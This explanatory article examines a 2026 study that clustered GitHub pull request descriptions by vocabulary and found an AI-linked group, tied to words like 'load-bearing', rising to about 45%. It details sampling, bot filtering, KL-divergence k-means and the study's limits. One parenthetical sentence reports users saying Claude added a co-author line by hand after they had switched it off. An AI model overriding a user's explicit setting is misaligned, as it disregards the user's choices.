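# AI-linked vocabulary in GitHub pull requests: how the August 2026 study reached 45% and how to judge the figure

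## What the study reported

In August 2026 the programmer Louis Abraham published an analysis of the words people use to describe software changes on GitHub. He sorted 47,464 descriptions into eight groups by vocabulary. One group grew from 1.0% of the sample at the start of 2025 to about 45% in the summer of 2026. Its most distinctive word was "load-bearing", which many programmers already associated with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The 45% is the share of sampled descriptions that fell into this group, but some readers took it as the share of GitHub's pull requests that Claude now writes.

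### Pull requests and the people behind them

GitHub is a website where programmers store code and work on it together. Each project has a repository, which holds the code and a record of past changes. Many repositories are public, so anyone can read the code and suggest changes.

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. Suppose someone notices that a calendar program shows the wrong day to users in New Zealand. They copy the code, fix the fault in the copy, and open a pull request asking the project to take the fix. GitHub displays the old and new lines together. The people who run the project can then comment, ask for revisions, and accept ("merge") or reject the change. Colleagues inside a company often review each other's work the same way.

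Anyone who opens a pull request can add an optional free-text description to explain to reviewers what the change does and why. Some people leave it blank or type a single line, and others write several paragraphs covering the cause of the fault, the fix and the tests they ran. Abraham's study examines only the text of these descriptions, not the code.

A coding agent is an AI system that can do most of this work itself. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs the tests, and can write the description and open the pull request. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot. Some agents work through their own accounts, which GitHub marks as bots. But an agent can also run on a programmer's computer with that programmer's login. GitHub then shows the programmer's name beside the text, just as it does when someone pastes in a description from a chat window.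 GitHub records which account submitted the text but can't reliably determine who wrote it.

Labels help only a little. Claude Code can add the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to a commit message, the note that goes with each saved change. A setting strips the line out, as Jadhav (2026), in *Claudialect*, points out, so its absence is weak evidence that a person did the writing. (Some users have reported the reverse problem, with the model typing the line in by hand after they had switched it off.)

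Abraham's own project, all of which is under his name, is a fair example of the difficulty. He told readers that he had used AI agents to make the page and had asked Claude for design ideas. One reader suggested he rewrite the readme, the repository's introductory document, because it sounded exactly like the writing it was about.

The study therefore uses the term "human-attributed" for pull requests from accounts that Abraham's filters did not identify as bots. The term does not indicate whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

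### The figure and what it is a share of

The 47,464 descriptions date from January 6, 2025 to August 17, 2026. Abraham's program divided them into eight vocabulary groups by putting together descriptions that use words in similar proportions. The program used neither a list of suspicious words nor labels showing which descriptions came from an AI. Every description had to go into one of the groups.

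Most of the groups have little to do with AI. Abraham called them "pretty uninteresting": one is French and Spanish, another is about design, and another is about frontend work (the part of a program that users see). The group that grew is different. One reader listed its top words as "load-bearing", "plainly", "quietly", "refusal" and "survived", and objected that these were ordinary English which he or she had used for years. They are ordinary, but the ranking is based on how much more often a word appears inside the group than outside it, so ordinary words can score very high. The name "AI-linked group" refers to the vocabulary of these descriptions. Determining whether AI wrote them requires other evidence.

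The AI-linked group made up 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 and about 45% in the four weeks ending August 17, 2026. The sample averages about 565 descriptions a week over the full 84 weeks. If the weeks were roughly equal, the last four contain about 2,260 descriptions, of which about 1,000 are in the AI-linked group. In a random sample of that size, chance moves a share near 45% by about two percentage points either way, so it cannot explain the rise from 1.0%. A biased sample or a misleading way of grouping the descriptions still could.

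The 45% is a share of sampled pull request descriptions attributed to humans. Abraham tried to remove bot accounts, so pull requests that an agent opens from its own account should not be in the total. Including them would change the percentage, but the direction is hard to predict without knowing how their descriptions are worded.

The 45% figure is a share of pull request descriptions, not of code. Each description counts once, whether the change corrects a spelling mistake or replaces ten thousand lines. If someone writes a fix by hand and has an agent describe it, the description could count as AI-linked. If an agent writes the fix and a person describes it in a hurried sentence, the description probably would not. In both cases, the result would be misleading about who wrote the code.

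Abraham's sample covers a small part of GitHub. Wayne (2026), in *The LLMs yearn for the spines*, used GitHub's search to count about 110 million public pull requests from January 1 to September 1, 2026. Abraham's sample has roughly 18,000 descriptions from 2026, or about one for every 6,000 pull requests in Wayne's count. That isn't a weakness in itself, since opinion polls work with far smaller fractions when the sample is drawn fairly. But multiplying 110 million by 45% to get 50 million AI-written pull requests would be a mistake, because Wayne's total includes bots and everything else that Abraham tried to leave out.

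A group's share can rise steeply without the other groups shrinking in absolute terms. If one of 100 descriptions at the start of 2025 was in the AI-linked group, the other 99 would make up 55% of a later total of 180. So if the number of human-attributed descriptions grew by 80%, people could still be writing as many of the older sort as before. Growth on that scale is plausible. By Wayne's count, the first eight months of 2026 brought roughly one and a half times as many pull requests as all of 2025, which makes the monthly rate more than double. Wayne's count includes bots, so it can't settle the matter for Abraham's population, but it does show that the 45% need not mean agents have displaced writing that people would otherwise have done, since much of the AI-linked writing may be additional.

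### How Abraham published it

Abraham published the study as a web page titled "The load-bearing vocabulary of Claude", with a public code repository and a post on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. It is not a journal paper and was not peer reviewed before publication, but readers can inspect the code, which is more than many journal papers allow. In the Hacker News discussion, Abraham wrote that the presentation was his real goal, "more than the model itself", meaning the statistical model that forms the groups.

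The informal format makes the study harder to cite. Abraham set the data and analysis to update daily through GitHub Actions, a service that runs programs automatically, so the page may show different numbers from those people quoted in August.

Abraham's early descriptions of the group differ. On August 27, 2026, the Mastodon user hrbrmstr (2026) quoted the page's summary, in which Abraham wrote that the group "appeared in 2026" and represented "45% of all human-attributed pull requests last month". The same day, the technology blogger Gruber (2026) quoted the readme, in which Abraham put the group at 1.0% of the corpus at the start of 2025 and 45% by the middle of 2026.

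Read literally, the summary and the readme conflict, because a group with 1.0% of the descriptions in early 2025 cannot have first appeared a year later. The readme is the better guide here, but its 1.0% also needs care. Every description had to go into one of eight groups, so some early ones were likely to land in the AI-linked group only because no other group suited them better. They might come from people who happened to write that way, from early AI text, or from noise. The summary's phrase "all human-attributed pull requests" is also less accurate than the readme's "corpus", because Abraham measured a sample. "Last month" has to mean the four weeks to August 17, not the calendar month of July.

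### Claude in the title

Users of Claude Code had been complaining about "load-bearing" for months before Abraham's page came out, so Abraham's audience would have understood the title at once. Jadhav traces the complaints to a bug report of April 26, 2026, filed after Anthropic's Opus 4.7 model arrived, and mentions a Hacker News thread with 229 comments on how to stop Claude from using the term. The title was also partly a joke. When a reader said that "load-bearing" could be a rude way of calling something full of nonsense, Abraham replied that this was intentional.

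No step in the method identifies a model. The program groups descriptions by their words, and Abraham then tracks the size of each group over time. This can't distinguish Claude from Codex, or either of them from a person who has picked up the same phrases. Abraham said on Hacker News that he was not tracking Claude's habits, only finding that one group of vocabulary was increasing. He thought tracking Claude would require labelled data, meaning descriptions whose origin is known independently of their wording. He had also tried building the release dates of AI models into the analysis, but found the result unconvincing and went back to something simpler. That failed attempt doesn't rule out Claude as the cause, but it leaves the published grouping with no direct link between the group's growth and any particular release.

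Many readers still linked the vocabulary to Claude, though it is not obviously Claude's alone. Gruber introduced the project as a demonstration of how repetitive Claude's word choice is in pull requests. One commenter on Hacker News went further and concluded that Claude had written about 40% of supposedly human-authored pull requests. The chart's title makes that conclusion understandable, and Claude may well account for a large part of the group. But the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts* explains "Claudish" as a nickname for the English of Claude Code "and other coding agents", and another Hacker News commenter reported seeing Codex use "load-bearing" and many of the same phrases.

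Treating 45% as Claude's share could therefore be wrong in two ways. The group may include text from other agents and from people, which would make the estimate too high. It may also miss descriptions that Claude wrote in plainer words or in French, since the program would probably put those elsewhere, and that would make the estimate too low. The grouping alone can't show which error is larger.

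### The first version and the enlarged one

Late in August, while people were still discussing the first results, Abraham announced on Hacker News that he was raising the sample to 1,000 pull requests a day. He later reported there that the new data was in place and came to more than 50 million words. Accounts of the study often mix up the original and enlarged datasets.

| | First version | Enlarged version, late August 2026 |
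|---|---|---|
| Pull requests sampled per day | 100 | 1,000 |
| Size of the dataset | 47,464 descriptions | more than 460,000 pull requests |
| Vocabulary groups | 8 | 10 |
| Latest share of the AI-linked group | about 45% | above 40% |

The Hacker News discussion began before the change and continued after it, which probably added to the confusion. One reader asks why there are eight groups in total, and another describes what is in "cluster 9".

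Abraham changed both the sample and the number of groups between versions, so the difference between 45% and "above 40%" doesn't show that the vocabulary had begun to fade. With ten groups, the program draws its boundaries in different places. A description near the edge of the AI-linked group in the first version may therefore belong to a neighbouring group in the second, even if its wording is the same. Measuring a decline would require following the share over time within a single version.

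In the enlarged version, with roughly ten times as much data, Abraham again found one group with this vocabulary, and it again contained more than two fifths of recent descriptions. The original result was therefore not an accident of which 100 pull requests came up each day. The enlarged version is a weaker check on the method, because any fault in the filters or the grouping that survived the enlargement would affect both versions. A quoted percentage and total should also come from the same column of the table. "45% of 460,000 pull requests" combines a percentage from the first version with a total from the second, and in either version the percentage describes only the most recent weeks, not the whole dataset.

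## Drawing the sample and removing automated accounts

Abraham drew the first version of his sample from GitHub's search, which can list public pull requests by when they were opened. For each day, his program picks a random time and keeps the first 100 pull requests opened in the next five minutes. It then combines every seven days into a week of 700 pull requests and counts only complete weeks. The 84 weeks run from Monday, January 6, 2025 through Sunday, August 16, 2026.

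The random times are repeatable. A program that makes random choices starts from a number called the random seed, and the same seed always gives the same choices. Abraham used the date as the seed, so a rerun for March 3, 2025 will select the same five-minute window. The fixed seed also kept him from redrawing a day until it looked better. The pull requests found in the window can still change a little, because people edit old descriptions, delete repositories and make public ones private.

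The search returned a full page of 100 pull requests every time, as Wayne's count of public pull requests would suggest. By that count, there were about 1,600 in an average five minutes of 2026 and about 700 in 2025. At those rates, the first 100 arrive in roughly 20 seconds in 2026 and 45 seconds in 2025, or somewhat longer in practice because Abraham left some automated accounts out of the search. The sample therefore covers less than a minute of each day's five-minute window.

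Pull requests opened within the same few seconds tend to be similar. A burst at 3 a.m. in London includes people at work in Beijing and hardly anyone in Paris, and a script that opens forty pull requests in a row can fill much of the page. The sample for the last four weeks comes from only 28 of these bursts, so the 45% is less certain than it would be if Abraham had drawn each description separately.

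### Why the first attempt failed

Abraham began with GH Archive, a public project that copies GitHub's feed of events, such as new pull requests and comments, into hourly files. Wayne called the archive the proper way to study the question and used GitHub's search only because the archive would have taken too long.

In Abraham's archive data, "load-bearing" appeared in only 17 documents. He found that this count was too low by a factor of 158, which would put the correct number at about 2,700. The archive had lost both events and text during 2025.

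The archive lost events because its program was reading only the first page of GitHub's feed. As the user bored-engineer pointed out in May 2024, in an issue that lukaszgryglicki had opened on the archive's tracker, the feed offers at most 300 events at a time, in three pages of 100. Whenever more than 100 events came in between two readings, the program missed the rest, so it would miss more as GitHub became busier.

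The text probably disappeared because GitHub changed the feed. In August 2025, GitHub announced that it would remove fields from several kinds of event, including pull requests, to make the feed respond faster (GitHub, 2025). It planned a trial for September 8 and the permanent change for October 7. The removed fields stayed available through GitHub's main programming interface, where a program can look up each pull request separately, but a project that only copies the feed would no longer receive them.

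The archive is missing the text of descriptions from October 2025 onward, the period when "load-bearing" became common. A researcher who didn't notice the gap would conclude that almost nobody uses the word. If the archive had instead lost nine descriptions in ten at random, Abraham could still have used it, because the share of descriptions containing a given word would have stayed about the same.

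Plotting the number of pull requests the archive has for each day, and how many of those have any text, can expose both problems. If the program is missing events, the first line tends to flatten out, with busy Tuesdays looking little busier than Sundays. If text is missing, the first line stays normal while the second drops sharply on a particular date, perhaps after a brief dip during GitHub's trial a month earlier. A real change in people's vocabulary wouldn't produce either pattern.

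The replacement method has its own weakness, which is that it can't establish whether the search covers every public pull request. Abraham takes 100 pull requests whether the day was busy or quiet, so his daily counts don't vary with activity, and a full page confirms only that the search returned results.

### Removing the bots

Many GitHub accounts are run by programs. One common type watches for new versions of the libraries a project uses and opens a pull request for each upgrade, often with the library's release notes pasted in. These notes can distort word counts. Wayne found more than 30,000 pull requests from 2022 that contained the word "ladder", and almost all of those he sampled were automatic upgrades of boto3, a library for Amazon's cloud services, whose release notes mentioned "ABR package ladders". Wayne avoided the problem by counting words only in titles. Abraham needed the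 descriptions, so he had to remove the automated accounts.

He excluded four common apps in the search itself, so their pull requests took up none of the 100 places. After the draw he removed Copilot and accounts with names ending in "[bot]" or "-bot". GitHub adds "[bot]" to the names of apps, while "-bot" is an informal convention for accounts that people set up for their scripts. This removed 7,901 pull requests from 1,042 accounts, about 13% of the collection. The accounts averaged fewer than eight pull requests each, so a short list of well-known bots would have missed most of them.

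A filter based on names will make mistakes. If a company gives its release script a name that sounds like a person's, the script's descriptions stay in the sample. These descriptions are likely to be repetitive and use plain technical words, so they would usually lower the AI-linked group's share. The filter may also have removed a few people who use the suffix in their own account names.

Removing upgrade notes raises the AI-linked share, since most of them would belong in other groups. Removing Copilot's descriptions, which are AI writing, lowers the share if they use AI-linked vocabulary. If the study removed bots from the last four weeks at the average rate, it dropped about 375 pull requests from that period. Restoring them all would make the share about 39% if none belonged in the AI-linked group and about 53% if all did. Including the four apps excluded from the search would widen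 that range further.

The filters don't remove agents that work through a programmer's own login. This probably raises the AI-linked share, and it also makes the trend harder to interpret. If a programmer switches from Copilot's account to running Claude Code on a laptop, their pull requests, previously excluded, enter the sample. If enough people did this in 2026, the AI-linked group would grow even if AI wrote no more descriptions than before.

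Abraham also kept no more than three descriptions per author per week. One account had posted the same sentence 147 times. If all 147 had fallen in one week, they would have made up a fifth of that week's 700 descriptions, and the sentence's words could have looked like a trend.

A weekly limit works only when the repeats come close together. If 147 copies were spread evenly over 84 weeks, there would be fewer than two a week, and all of them would pass. Few authors will reach the limit just by being busy, because Abraham samples so small a fraction of GitHub that someone who opened 100 pull requests over a week would rarely appear even once. To appear four times, an author almost has to open several pull requests within seconds of each other, which usually means a script or someone running several agents at once. When agents are responsible, the limit slightly lowers the AI-linked share.

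### From 58,800 to 47,464

Eighty-four full weeks of 700 make 58,800 pull requests, but the study has 47,464 descriptions. The bots account for most of the difference.

| Stage | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 84 weeks of 700 | | 58,800 |
| Accounts with bot names, and Copilot | 7,901 | 50,899 |
| Author limit, blank descriptions, and descriptions with no usable words | 3,435 | 47,464 |

The 3,435 in the last row comes from subtraction and includes descriptions dropped for several reasons. The author limit removed some. Others must have been blank, since a program can't sort a description that has no words. Others may have had text but no usable words, because Abraham's program ignores words that are too rare.

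Dropping pull requests with blank descriptions probably raises the AI-linked share, because people often leave the description empty and agents rarely do. The effect looks small in this sample. Even if all 3,435 missing pull requests were blank and spread evenly over the 84 weeks, counting them would lower the 45% only to about 42%.

That small number is a little surprising. It is less than 7% of the pull requests left after bots were removed, yet research on code review suggests that developers often leave descriptions blank. Anyone repeating the measurement should count blank descriptions separately for each week. If they became rarer as agents spread, some of the change happened in pull requests that the study leaves out.

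### What the sample represents

GitHub's official annual report on site activity, *Octoverse* (2025), gave an average of 43.2 million merged pull requests a month, up 23% on the year before. By spring 2026 the figure was 90 million a month, according to GitHub's chief technology officer, Vlad Fedorov, whose update basilsworkshop discussed at the time in *Ninety Million Pull Requests*. Fedorov attributed the growth to work by agents, which had sped up sharply from mid-December 2025. *Octoverse* (2026) covers the year to September 30, 2026. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reported that year's total as 1.3 billion merged pull requests, or about 108 million a month.

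Wayne counted only about 14 million public pull requests a month in 2026, even including unmerged ones. GitHub's totals are nearly eight times as large, so most of the pull requests in them must come from private repositories, which Abraham's search can't cover. The 45% could be too high or too low for private work, because some companies pay for coding agents and expect their staff to use them, while others restrict them.

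Abraham samples pull requests when people open them, whether or not projects later merge them, while GitHub's monthly totals count only merged ones. If projects reject AI-written changes more often than others, the AI-linked share would be smaller among merged pull requests than among opened ones.

Abraham sets a sample size of 700 for every week, however busy GitHub was. That suits a chart of weekly shares, because a quiet week in early 2025 gets as large a sample as a busy one in 2026. But the AI-linked share of all 47,464 descriptions would underestimate the share of all pull requests opened over the 84 weeks, because the later weeks had far more pull requests and far more of this vocabulary.

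The same thing happens on a smaller scale within each week. Saturday and Sunday supply two sevenths of the sample, although fewer people work then. Every minute also has the same chance of selection, so a pull request opened in a quiet hour is more likely to be sampled. The 45% is too high if people rely on agents more for weekend projects than for office work, and too low if they rely on them less. GitHub's search shows how many public pull requests were opened on any day, so a repeat of the study could correct for the weekends by weighting each day's descriptions by that day's total.

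## Sorting descriptions by their words

Abraham's program reduces each of the 47,464 descriptions to a count of its words. It ignores word order, so "the test broke the build" and "the build broke the test" have the same counts. It also splits most phrases into separate words. "Load-bearing" counts as one word because of its hyphen, but "smoking gun", another phrase readers associate with Claude, counts as two. In an early prototype, Abraham tried to detect sentence patterns such as "it's not this, it's that", but he couldn't see how to do it systematically.

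### Which words count

A word enters the vocabulary only if it appears at least 45 times, in at least 25 descriptions, from at least 20 accounts. The program ignores every other word when it compares descriptions.

The sample contains about five million words, so 45 uses is about nine per million. Rarer words would distort Abraham's ranking, which orders words by how much more common they are inside a group than outside it. A surname that appeared once inside the group and nowhere else would be infinitely more common there, and words like this would fill the top of the ranking.

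The other two requirements deal with repetition. A single description with a pasted error log can use a word 60 times, so Abraham also requires the word to appear in at least 25 descriptions. One team can post the same standard text hundreds of times, so he requires those descriptions to come from at least 20 accounts. The word "pullrequest" appeared in 201 descriptions but was excluded because they came from only 17 accounts. Those accounts probably shared a template or a script. If the word had been included, the program might have formed a group around their standard text.

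The wording habits of a popular coding agent easily meet the account requirement, because the agent posts through the logins of everyone who uses it. Wording fashions among programmers do too, so the requirement can't be used to distinguish them from an agent's habits.

"Pullrequest" passed the thresholds in the later, enlarged version, where a reader found it at the head of one of the ten groups. This is probably because the thresholds are fixed numbers. With ten times as many pull requests, a word previously used by 17 accounts can easily reach 20. Repeating the study on a larger sample would require higher thresholds to keep local jargon out.

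### Forming the groups

The summary on Abraham's page, which hrbrmstr quotes, gives the method as "KL-divergence k-means". K-means is a standard procedure for dividing data into a chosen number of groups, here eight. KL divergence measures how badly one set of word frequencies is predicted by another, and it is zero when the two are identical. The program works like this:

1. Turn each description into a list of word frequencies, p. If two of its five words are "test", then p(test) is 0.40.
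2. Start with eight other lists of word frequencies, q, one for each group.
3. Compare the description with all eight lists, and put it in the group whose list has the smallest KL divergence from it. The divergence is the sum, over all the words, of p(w) ln(p(w)/q(w)), where ln is the natural logarithm.
4. Recompute each group's list from the descriptions now in the group.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the descriptions stop changing groups.

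As an example of step 3, suppose the whole vocabulary is "seam" (a place where two parts of a program meet), "bump" (to move to a newer version of a library) and "test". There are two groups, with lists A and B, and a description uses "seam" twice, "bump" once and "test" twice.

| Word | Uses | p | List A | List B | p ln(p/A) | p ln(p/B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seam | 2 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.09 | 0.83 |
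| bump | 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.14 | −0.20 |
| test | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.63 |

The description diverges from list A by 0.049 and from list B by 0.629, so it joins A. "Test" makes no difference because it is equally common in both lists. "Bump" counts 0.34 towards B, but "seam" counts 0.92 towards A because it is eight times as common in the description as in list B.

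Another way to justify this rule is to imagine a machine that writes by drawing words at random, each with the frequency given in a list. With list A, the probability that it draws these five words in a particular order is 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.004. With list B it is 0.00022, so the words are about 18 times as probable with list A.

The two calculations always agree. For a description of n words, the logarithm of that probability is the sum of n × p(w) × ln q(w), which equals n times the sum of p(w) ln p(w), minus n times the KL divergence. The first term depends only on the description, so it is the same for every list. The words are therefore most probable under the list with the smallest divergence. In the example, the divergences differ by 0.580. Multiplying by five words gives 2.90, and e to the power 2.90 is about 18, the ratio of the two probabilities.

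The multiplication by n makes the program sort long descriptions much more firmly than short ones. The average description in the sample has about 105 words. If one list scores only 0.05 per word higher than another, the words of an average description are still about 190 times as probable under the better list. For the description "fix typo", the same gap leaves the choice close to even, and one word decides it. A figure like 190 overstates the certainty, though, because real words don't occur independently. Someone who writes "database" once will probably write it again in the next sentence, and the second use adds little evidence.

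The program still puts every description in exactly one group, even when another group fits almost as well. The readme that Gruber quotes calls the groups "eight ways of writing", but a single description can easily contain two of them. For example, a programmer may type a paragraph about why a change matters and let an agent add the list of tests. The program averages the two styles and counts the whole description as either inside or outside the AI-linked group.

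### Why KL divergence

Ordinary k-means uses squared distance, the sum of the squared differences between word frequencies. This works badly for words because a few very common ones dominate the total. Suppose "the" makes up 5.5% of one group's words and 5.0% of everyone else's, while "load-bearing" occurs 93 times per million words in the group and 0.76 times per million elsewhere, as it does in Abraham's data. The difference in "the" then adds about 3,000 times as much to the squared distance as the difference in "load-bearing". KL divergence gives "load-bearing" more weight, roughly 0.00035 compared with 0.00024 for "the".

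Banerjee, Merugu, Dhillon and colleagues (2005) supplied the theory for this substitution in *Clustering with Bregman Divergences*. A Bregman divergence starts from a curve that bends upward. You draw the tangent to the curve at one point, q, and measure the gap between the tangent and the curve at another point, p. If the curve is x², the gap is the squared distance. If it is x ln x, the gap is p ln(p/q) − p + q, and adding this up over all the words gives the KL divergence, because the frequencies in each list sum to one and the extra terms cancel. (The comparison of "the" with "load-bearing" uses this formula for each word.)

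Banerjee and colleagues showed that the two-step procedure of k-means works for every divergence in this family. The best list for a group is always the average of its members, so step 4 only has to compute that average. Neither step can increase the total divergence between the descriptions and their lists, and the number of ways to divide the descriptions is finite, so the program eventually stops. It may stop at a division that is better than similar ones but not the best possible, so the starting lists can affect the final groups.

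The direction of the comparison also matters, because KL divergence from p to q isn't the same as from q to p. In the direction Abraham uses, a word absent from the description adds nothing to the sum. This is useful because a 105-word description leaves out nearly all of the vocabulary. In the other direction, any absent word would make the divergence infinite.

### Zeros and long descriptions

A word missing from a group's list does cause a problem. If a description contains "seam" and the list gives "seam" a frequency of zero, step 3 divides by zero and the divergence is infinite. The writing machine could never have produced that description from that list, so the program would rule the group out, however well the other words fit.

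This would happen often in Abraham's data. "Load-bearing" occurs only three times outside the AI-linked group, so at least four of the other seven groups must have a zero for it in their lists. If the program treated a zero as meaning that the word could never appear, a single "load-bearing" would keep a description out of at least four of the eight groups.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which means adding a small amount to every count before calculating the frequencies. For example, suppose a list is based on 1,000 words, with "seam" at 0, "bump" at 600 and "test" at 400. Its divergence from the five-word description in the table is infinite. Adding one use to each word lowers the divergence to about 2.18. The fit is still poor, but the description is no longer impossible under the list. Adding a thousandth of a use instead gives a divergence of about 4.94.

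The amount of smoothing affects which group a description joins, and it affects rare words most. The seven other groups average about 560,000 words each. In a list of that size, one added use gives "load-bearing" a frequency of 1.8 per million, more than twice its real frequency outside the AI-linked group. Any working version of the program has to handle zeros, but a person repeating the study should copy the smoothing in Abraham's code exactly, even if another amount seems more natural.

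The weight given to long descriptions is another setting to copy. In step 4 the program can average the word frequencies of a group's members, which counts every description equally, or pool all their words, which gives long descriptions more weight. Suppose list A's group contains the five-word description from the table and a 100-word description in which "seam" occurs 60 times. Averaging makes the new frequency of "seam" 0.50, while pooling makes it 0.59 because the long description supplies 100 of the 105 words.

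Pooling lets a few very long descriptions pull a list toward their own subject, while equal weighting gives a description that reads "fix typo" as much influence as a page of explanation. Length makes no difference in step 3, because it multiplies all eight divergences by the same number and the smallest stays smallest. But the choice of weighting changes the lists in step 4, and different lists lead to different assignments in the next round, so two people could start from the same descriptions and end up with somewhat different shares.

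### Counting the weekly shares

None of the five steps uses a date. Abraham pools the descriptions from all 84 weeks, forms the groups, and only then counts how many of each week's descriptions fell into each group. Shuffling the dates at random would leave the groups unchanged and make the chart flat.

Abraham's program had no way to favour a group because it was growing. This matters because if he had chosen words that became more common in 2026 and then counted the descriptions containing them, he would have been certain to find a rise.

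The words themselves can still indicate when a description was written. For example, a group of descriptions about a programming tool released in 2026 would contain the tool's name and would also climb from almost nothing. This seems a small worry for the AI-linked group, because "plainly" and "quietly" aren't names, and programmers could have used them just as well in January 2025.

Using all the weeks together also means that new descriptions can affect old results. Abraham's page updates daily, and if the lists shift a little as data arrives, some descriptions from early 2025 will change groups and the starting figure of 1.0% will move.

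Abraham also tested the program by planting a style of writing whose share rose to 35%, and the program recovered it. This is good evidence that the code does what he intended, because a bug that mixed up the weeks or put descriptions in the wrong groups would probably have spoiled the result.

But real descriptions may be harder to sort, because people edit what an agent writes, agents fill in a project's template, and programmers pick up phrases from both. A harder test would include descriptions written half in one style and half in another, and check what share the program reports.

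Another useful test would run k-means on descriptions with no separate style, because it divides any data into the number of groups it is given. If every programmer on GitHub had drifted slowly toward the same new vocabulary, k-means would still have produced eight groups. One of them would probably have contained the descriptions written in the later style, and its share would have climbed much as the AI-linked group's did.

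A fairly simple check is to calculate, for each recent description, how much better or worse per word the AI-linked list fits than the best of the other seven. If there are two kinds of description, a chart of these differences should have two humps. A single hump that moves a little further each month would suggest a general drift, and the 45% would then depend heavily on where the program put the boundary.

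### Ranking the distinctive words

Once the groups are fixed, Abraham divides each word's frequency inside a group by its frequency outside it and ranks the words by the result. "Load-bearing" ranks first for the AI-linked group. It occurs 98 times inside the group (93 per million words) and 3 times outside it (0.76 per million), so it is about 120 times as common inside.

Dividing the number of uses by the rate per million words gives the amount of text in each part of the sample. The group has 98 uses at 93 per million, so it contains about 1.05 million words. The rest of the sample has 3 uses at 0.76 per million, so it contains about 3.95 million words. The group therefore makes up about 21% of the 5.0 million total.

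The total word count averages 105 words for each of the 47,464 descriptions. The enlarged version averages about 109, with more than 50 million words in more than 460,000 pull requests. These similar averages suggest that the counts for "load-bearing" are sound and that they describe the first version.

The group's 21% share of words is lower than 45% because it covers the whole period, including the many months when the group was small. Even so, 21% may be surprisingly high. Suppose, as the page's summary implies, that the group's share of descriptions stayed at 1% through the 52 weeks of 2025 and rose in a straight line to 45% over the other 32. The group would then make up only about 9% of all descriptions. To account for 21% of the words, its descriptions would need to average about 240 words, compared with about 90 for the rest.

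The real curve won't be a straight line, and an earlier rise would make the difference smaller. But you would expect agents to write longer descriptions, and one reader said his own commit messages were about a tenth the length of Claude's. If the estimate is roughly right, AI-linked descriptions contained about two thirds of the words in the last four weeks, though they made up less than half of the descriptions.

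"Load-bearing" is rare even in the AI-linked group, despite the impression the study's title can give. It appears there 93 times per million words, or on average once in nearly 11,000 words. The group has only 98 uses of the word over the entire period, but about 1,000 descriptions from the last four weeks alone, so at least nine in ten of its descriptions don't contain the word. Those descriptions are in the group because of many other words, each of which has a small effect on the sorting.

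A single use of "load-bearing" does not determine which group a description is sorted into. The word is about 120 times as common in the AI-linked group as in the rest of the sample, but ten ordinary words that are each 40% less common in that group would cancel out its effect.

The ratio of 120 is uncertain because it depends on just three uses outside the group. If there had been six by chance, the ratio would be about 60. The grouping also inflates the ratio a little, because the program sorts descriptions into the group partly by whether they contain "load-bearing", which makes the word more common there.

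One reader compared the ranking to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. Some word had to come first, and whichever did would look like a discovery. The result is more convincing because people had already been complaining about Claude's "load-bearing" for months, and the program ranked it first without being given a list of words to look for. This doesn't apply to most of the words below it, which people recognised as typical of Claude only after seeing them in the ranking.

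The reader's list that began with "load-bearing" and "plainly" probably came from the first version. Another reader picked out "outright", "genuine", "died", "nothing", "worse" and "ever" in the enlarged version. Others noticed "eleven", "unit-tested" and "vacuous", though it isn't clear which version they saw.

The multiples beside the words on the page compare how common each word is inside the group with how common it is outside. They don't measure growth over time, but readers easily misunderstood them. One described "died" and "nothing" as having grown more than tenfold, and another asked what "shipped" was 17 times more common than. If "shipped" is 17 times as common inside the group, and the group went from 1% to 45% of all the words, the word's frequency in the whole sample would have risen about sevenfold. The frequency of "sidecar", which a reader looked up and found to be 3.6 times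 as common inside, would have roughly doubled.

A word can also rank low even if Claude writes it often, because frequent use outside the group lowers the ratio. One reader was shocked not to see "shape" near the top, and Abraham guessed that many people use it anyway, for example when they discuss frontend work. The ranking favours words that hardly anyone else used, so it is a poor guide to which words are most common in AI writing.

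### What the other groups contain

The groups that Abraham mentioned (French and Spanish, design and frontend) come from the first version. Sorting by words naturally produces groups like these, because people writing about buttons and colours use different words from people writing about databases, whatever their style.

French and Spanish descriptions are easy to separate from English ones because their most common words almost never appear in English. They share a group partly because both languages use "de", "la" and "que". The program also has only eight groups, and dividing the much larger set of English descriptions improves the sorting more than separating French from Spanish would.

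When Abraham enlarged the data, he added a way to browse the other groups, so more is known about the ten groups in that version. One reader found that, apart from the French and Spanish group and the AI-linked one, the groups contained mostly technical terms, with many abbreviations and command-line flags (codes typed after a command to change what it does). Another reader found what looked like usernames near the top of group 4, just after "pullrequest". Group 6 seemed to contain names of repositories or tags, and group 9 contained names of branches, the separate lines of work within a project.

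People rarely write sentences made up of usernames and branch names, so much of that text probably comes from templates, scripts and pasted release notes. If so, some automated writing got past the account filters. It counts toward the total but not toward the AI-linked group, so it would make the group's share lower than it is among descriptions that a person or an agent wrote.

The technical groups also suggest that the AI-linked group may just reflect descriptions written in ordinary prose. One reader pointed out that it was the only group in the enlarged version made of ordinary English prose, and recommended repeating the analysis with English words alone. Another thought the data showed that descriptions used to be barely English and that AI had started writing them in proper sentences. On that view, "nothing" and "ever" rank high because people who quickly list file names don't use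 those words, and a description with three careful paragraphs might land in the AI-linked group even if a person wrote it.

This must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. Far more than one in a hundred programmers wrote their descriptions in English sentences at the start of 2025, but the group had only 1.0% of the descriptions then. Most of that earlier prose fitted one of the technical lists better. Repeating the analysis on English descriptions alone would show how much of the rise remains when full sentences no longer set the group apart.

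## Testing the result: reruns, changed settings and plain word counts

The margin of about two percentage points on the 45% assumes that Abraham drew each description separately. It is 1.96 times the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the share and n is the number of descriptions in the last four weeks. The study's weekly average suggests about 2,300 descriptions, which gives a margin of 2.0 points for a share of 45%. With nothing removed, 100 descriptions a day for 28 days would make 2,800, and the margin would be 1.8 points.

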